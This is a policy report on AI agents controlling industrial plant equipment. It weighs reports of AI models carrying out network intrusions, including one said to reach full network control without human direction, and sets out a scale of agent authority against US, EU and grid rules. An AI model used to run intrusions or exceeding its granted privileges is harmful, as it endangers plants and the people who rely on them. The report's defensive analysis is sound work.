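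A separate report, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), covers 18 American and Chinese models and concludes that the best have "crossed into autonomous cyber operations". According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*, the main result is that one leading model went from first access to full control of a network without human direction. Controlling a network is a step towards reaching a plant's equipment, but this result doesn't show what the equipment would do.

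Dragos's evidence comes from a real intruder's attacks on real victims and their defences, which no laboratory can match. However, its detailed case ends in February 2026, and newer models have come out since. The model in that case, Claude, also never got into the plant network, so the case can't show whether Claude would have known what to do with a pump or a valve. Its failure at a login is weak evidence that it lacked industrial skill.

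Unlike Monterrey, the laboratory tests show that a model connected to a controller can gather some of the missing knowledge by trial and error. But the tests don't show that an intruder with such a model would have got past the staff at the Polish heat plant or the storage tank in Braham.

Companies on both sides have a commercial interest. Dragos sells the plant network monitoring it recommends, and Booz Allen sells a defence against AI attackers. The US agencies sell no products, but they have published no case in which less expert attackers caused physical harm.

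Distinguishing between stopping equipment and damaging it resolves much of the disagreement. An intruder who only wants to stop equipment has never needed much process knowledge. The attacks on water utilities used basic weaknesses, and the intruders could interrupt a pump without understanding the chemistry of drinking water. AI probably helps such intruders mainly by making attacks faster, as Dragos describes, and by letting them attack more sites at once.

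Destroying equipment on purpose has usually required the kind of knowledge that Boden and Stuxnet's makers had. The tests are a reason for concern because an agent that can learn how a process responds could replace some of that knowledge. No public case shows an intruder's model doing this in a working plant, but owners who rely on their equipment being obscure are taking a growing risk, since Dragos itself expects intruders to need less industrial skill as models improve.

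The two sides disagree less about how to protect these systems. Dragos recommends strong authentication and secure remote access, and the agencies want PLCs off the internet. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that AI makes the problem more urgent, but that the main lesson is still to deny attackers a path to critical systems. Dragos adds that prevention alone will work less well as models improve, so owners also need to detect intruders who get through.

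Future intrusions may not settle the question, because an intruder's use of AI doesn't always leave traces. Investigators know what the models did in Monterrey because researchers recovered the intruder's files. At the smaller Polish plant, resetting the PLCs restored production but erased their logs, and the intruders had wrecked the device they had entered through. If a model had helped choose which controllers to stop, the equipment would probably have held no record of it.

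## How much authority official guidance would grant

An owner who connects an agent on purpose can decide beforehand how much it may do. For the heated tank, the choices form a scale of five steps:

1. Read only: the agent reads the temperature and the valve opening and reports on them.
2. Advise: it recommends a setpoint of 58 °C, and an operator decides whether to enter it.
3. Act after approval: it prepares the change and sends it once an operator agrees.
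4. Act within fixed limits: it moves the setpoint between 58 and 62 °C without asking.
5. Change the program: it can edit the control program, including the 70 °C ceiling.

The scale ranks permissions, and a higher step doesn't always bring more physical leverage. An agent allowed to change one tank's temperature by 2 °C has less leverage than an adviser whose recommendations a boiler operator always follows. None of the official documents uses this scale, so placing them on it takes some interpretation.

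### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most direct official advice is the December 2025 guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its list of AI uses, language models appear only at levels 4 and 5, and the simplest models have the most direct control. At level 1, some PLCs run small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. At levels 2 and 3, models only warn operators, predict maintenance needs or recommend actions.

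The list records where companies typically use each kind of AI. It doesn't forbid using a language model at level 2, where some products already let these models write setpoints.

The agencies are firmer about safety decisions, which language models "almost certainly should not" make because they can hallucinate and may be too unreliable. How much this rules out depends on what counts as a safety decision. Shutting off the boiler's fuel is clearly one, and a careful owner would also count postponing a relief valve's inspection, although it looks like ordinary scheduling.

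For other decisions, the agencies advise owners to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop. "Limit" is weaker than "prohibit", so an owner could still let an agent act alone within a narrow range, though the agencies don't say how narrow.

Official guidance says surprisingly little about AI that changes control logic. It advises owners to use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person has to step in. This advice is hardly stricter than the advice on setpoints, even though an agent with engineering authority can remove the limits that make a setpoint change safe.

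Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform to trigger that switch, and add its possible failures to their emergency plans. For the heated tank, the agent's last setpoint stays in force after the agent is disconnected, so the fallback would also need to restore a known value, such as 60 °C.

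The agencies prefer that plants send data out instead of giving AI standing access. This approach suits the two lowest steps of the scale. For agents that do more, the agencies recommend logging the AI under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish its commands from an operator's. They also want owners to be able to switch off AI features in the products they buy.

All of this is advice. The agencies state that following it is voluntary and that it overrides no existing law.

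### Permissions for single values

In April 2026 the American agency CISA published more detailed advice on access in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, being inside the network doesn't by itself give a user or device access, and the system keeps checking who is asking and whether the request makes sense. The guide never mentions AI, but most of its advice applies to an AI agent because the agent needs an account or a connection like any other user.

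The main change is that an owner can grant permissions one value at a time. CISA describes separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The food factory could let its agent read everything about the tank but write only the setpoint. The agent then couldn't switch the loop to manual mode, where the 70 °C ceiling has no effect.

This kind of permission controls which value the agent can change, but not by how much. An agent allowed to write the setpoint can write any number the program accepts, so the program still needs its own limits.

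The guide is much stricter about program changes than the December guidance. Every change should go through a formal management-of-change review, with a full backup before and after. For critical systems, changing the control logic should require a second proof of identity, which in many plants is physical access to the equipment. An agent doesn't have that access. Permission to do such work should be time-limited. Safety systems should be on a separate part of the network from control systems.

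Old equipment often can't enforce these rules. CISA notes that most OT networks operate without authentication, so a PLC may be unable to distinguish an agent from an operator. The suggested remedy is to put protections around the equipment, for example by routing all remote access through one closely monitored computer. The agencies also say operators must keep a way to get in during an emergency, even if it bypasses the usual checks.

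In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released a third document, on the careful adoption of AI agents in general. They warned that an agent could gain more privileges than its owner intended. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, they advise starting with lower-risk tasks and expanding from there. In a plant, that would mean starting with read-only access.

### Binding rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them, but the Act doesn't require a person to approve each action.

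These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the necessary standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the uses for which they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028.

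The amendment also redefined a safety component as a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose the boiler supplied a town's heating network and an agent adjusted its pressure to save fuel, which the developer would call optimisation. Whether a failure would endanger anybody depends on the other safeguards. With an independent SIS and a working relief valve, a bad setpoint would probably end in a shutdown, though even that might count as a danger if it left homes without heat in January. If the agent could also reprogram the SIS, it might burst the vessel. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one plant and not in another, so an owner would need to know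 the agent's physical leverage to judge its legal status.

The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompany draft guidelines, mostly leave advisory systems outside the high-risk class. A system that predicts power cuts and warns the grid's control centre is excluded because it doesn't act by itself and is only one precaution among several. A system that forecasts grid imbalances is also excluded, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway".

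Two of the examples are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it flags the anomalies for an operator to check. The importance of the decision may explain the difference, but a developer could easily describe the same product either way. None of the examples for water, gas, heating or electricity is an agent that changes setpoints, the case where plant owners would most need an answer.

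A developer that has sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling that system without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Developers may replace an agent's underlying language model several times a year, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether regulators treat that as a significant change.

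The amendment exempts machines from most of the AI Act's high-risk duties and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, explains that a manufacturer should then not need two separate assessments for one machine. The Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive in January 2027, so new machines may be on sale for up to about 18 months before its AI requirements apply.

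### Binding rules for the American grid

Operators of the high-voltage grid in the United States must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), an order of 19 March that took effect on 26 May, approved 11 revised standards. The revisions let companies securely use new technologies, especially virtualization, in which one physical computer runs several simulated ones. They also let a company depart from some requirements that its equipment can't meet. FERC was uneasy about companies deciding this for themselves, and told NERC to write criteria for oversight and for alternative protection.

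A separate standard, CIP-003-9, took effect on 1 April, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). It requires companies to be able to identify and cut off suppliers' remote connections, even at sites whose failure would have a low impact on the grid, so it matters for agents that run on a supplier's computers.

The CIP standards govern access to the grid's computers and changes to them, without distinguishing between an agent that advises and one that acts. Their stricter requirements, which apply to medium- and high-impact systems, also cover less of the grid than they used to. NERC (2026) finds that most of the OT that keeps the grid running is now outside those categories, partly because small sites and outside operators have become more important.

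### Where the documents fall on the scale

| Step | December 2025 guidance | April 2026 zero-trust guide | EU AI Act, critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Permits, and prefers that the plant sends the data out | Permits for chosen values | Permits, usually without high-risk duties |
| Advise | Permits, but people make the safety decisions | Doesn't address | Permits, usually without high-risk duties |
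| Act after approval | Permits | Permits for chosen values, but doesn't address approval of single commands | Permits, with high-risk duties if a failure would endanger people |
| Act within fixed limits | Discourages, but doesn't forbid | Permits for chosen values, but doesn't address the size of a change | Same as above |
| Change the program | Permits with thresholds or human intervention | Permits after formal review and a second proof of identity | Same as above |

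The CIP standards do not address AI at any of the five steps, and the Commission still has to write the AI requirements for machines.

No document in the table limits how large a physical change an agent may cause. An owner could follow all of them and still let an agent change 40 tanks at once, as long as an operator pressed "approve". The owner has to work out a safe range from the plant's own hazard study.

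### Too strict for automation?

Some owners will object that approving every action defeats the purpose of automation. Google's cooling system chose new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. At one minute each, approving these choices would have taken a person 4.8 hours a day for a single data centre. Google instead limited the system to a narrow range of settings.

The agencies give AI's slow responses, as well as safety, as a reason for human involvement. Waiting for a person makes a response slower still, so this reason makes sense only if ordinary controllers keep running the fast loops while the AI and the person handle slower decisions.

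The objection is strong against approving routine changes one by one, since human approval catches only some bad commands, but much weaker against approving a range in advance. An engineer can spend a day deciding that 58 to 62 °C is safe for the tank, after which nobody has to approve the 288 daily changes within that range. Changes to the program are rarer and harder to check, so reviewing each one takes less work overall and gives more protection.

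### Too weak without enforcement?

The opposite objection is that voluntary advice won't be followed where staff and money are short. The December guidance calls for AI specialists, security teams, regular audits, test equipment and simulated attacks. A small town like Braham is unlikely to have all of these at its waterworks. CISA concedes that some of the measures it recommends may cost too much, including tools that list every device on a network and separate systems for testing software updates.

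Binding rules don't solve this yet. The CIP standards are lightest for small sites, and the AI Act's duties for infrastructure are a year away. Inspections can also miss important problems, as the audits at Buncefield did.

The cheapest protection is to give the agent no write access. This requires no specialist staff and makes much of the other advice unnecessary, but a small utility can do it only if the supplier's product allows it. The agencies tell owners to negotiate such terms in their contracts, but a town buying one system has little bargaining power.

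Rules for suppliers would probably help small plants more than further advice to owners would. If suppliers had to deliver agents with write access turned off, that safer setting would spread as widely as the weak set-ups behind the attacks on American water utilities. The AI Act puts most of its duties on developers, but an agent sold only to optimise a plant may not be subject to them.
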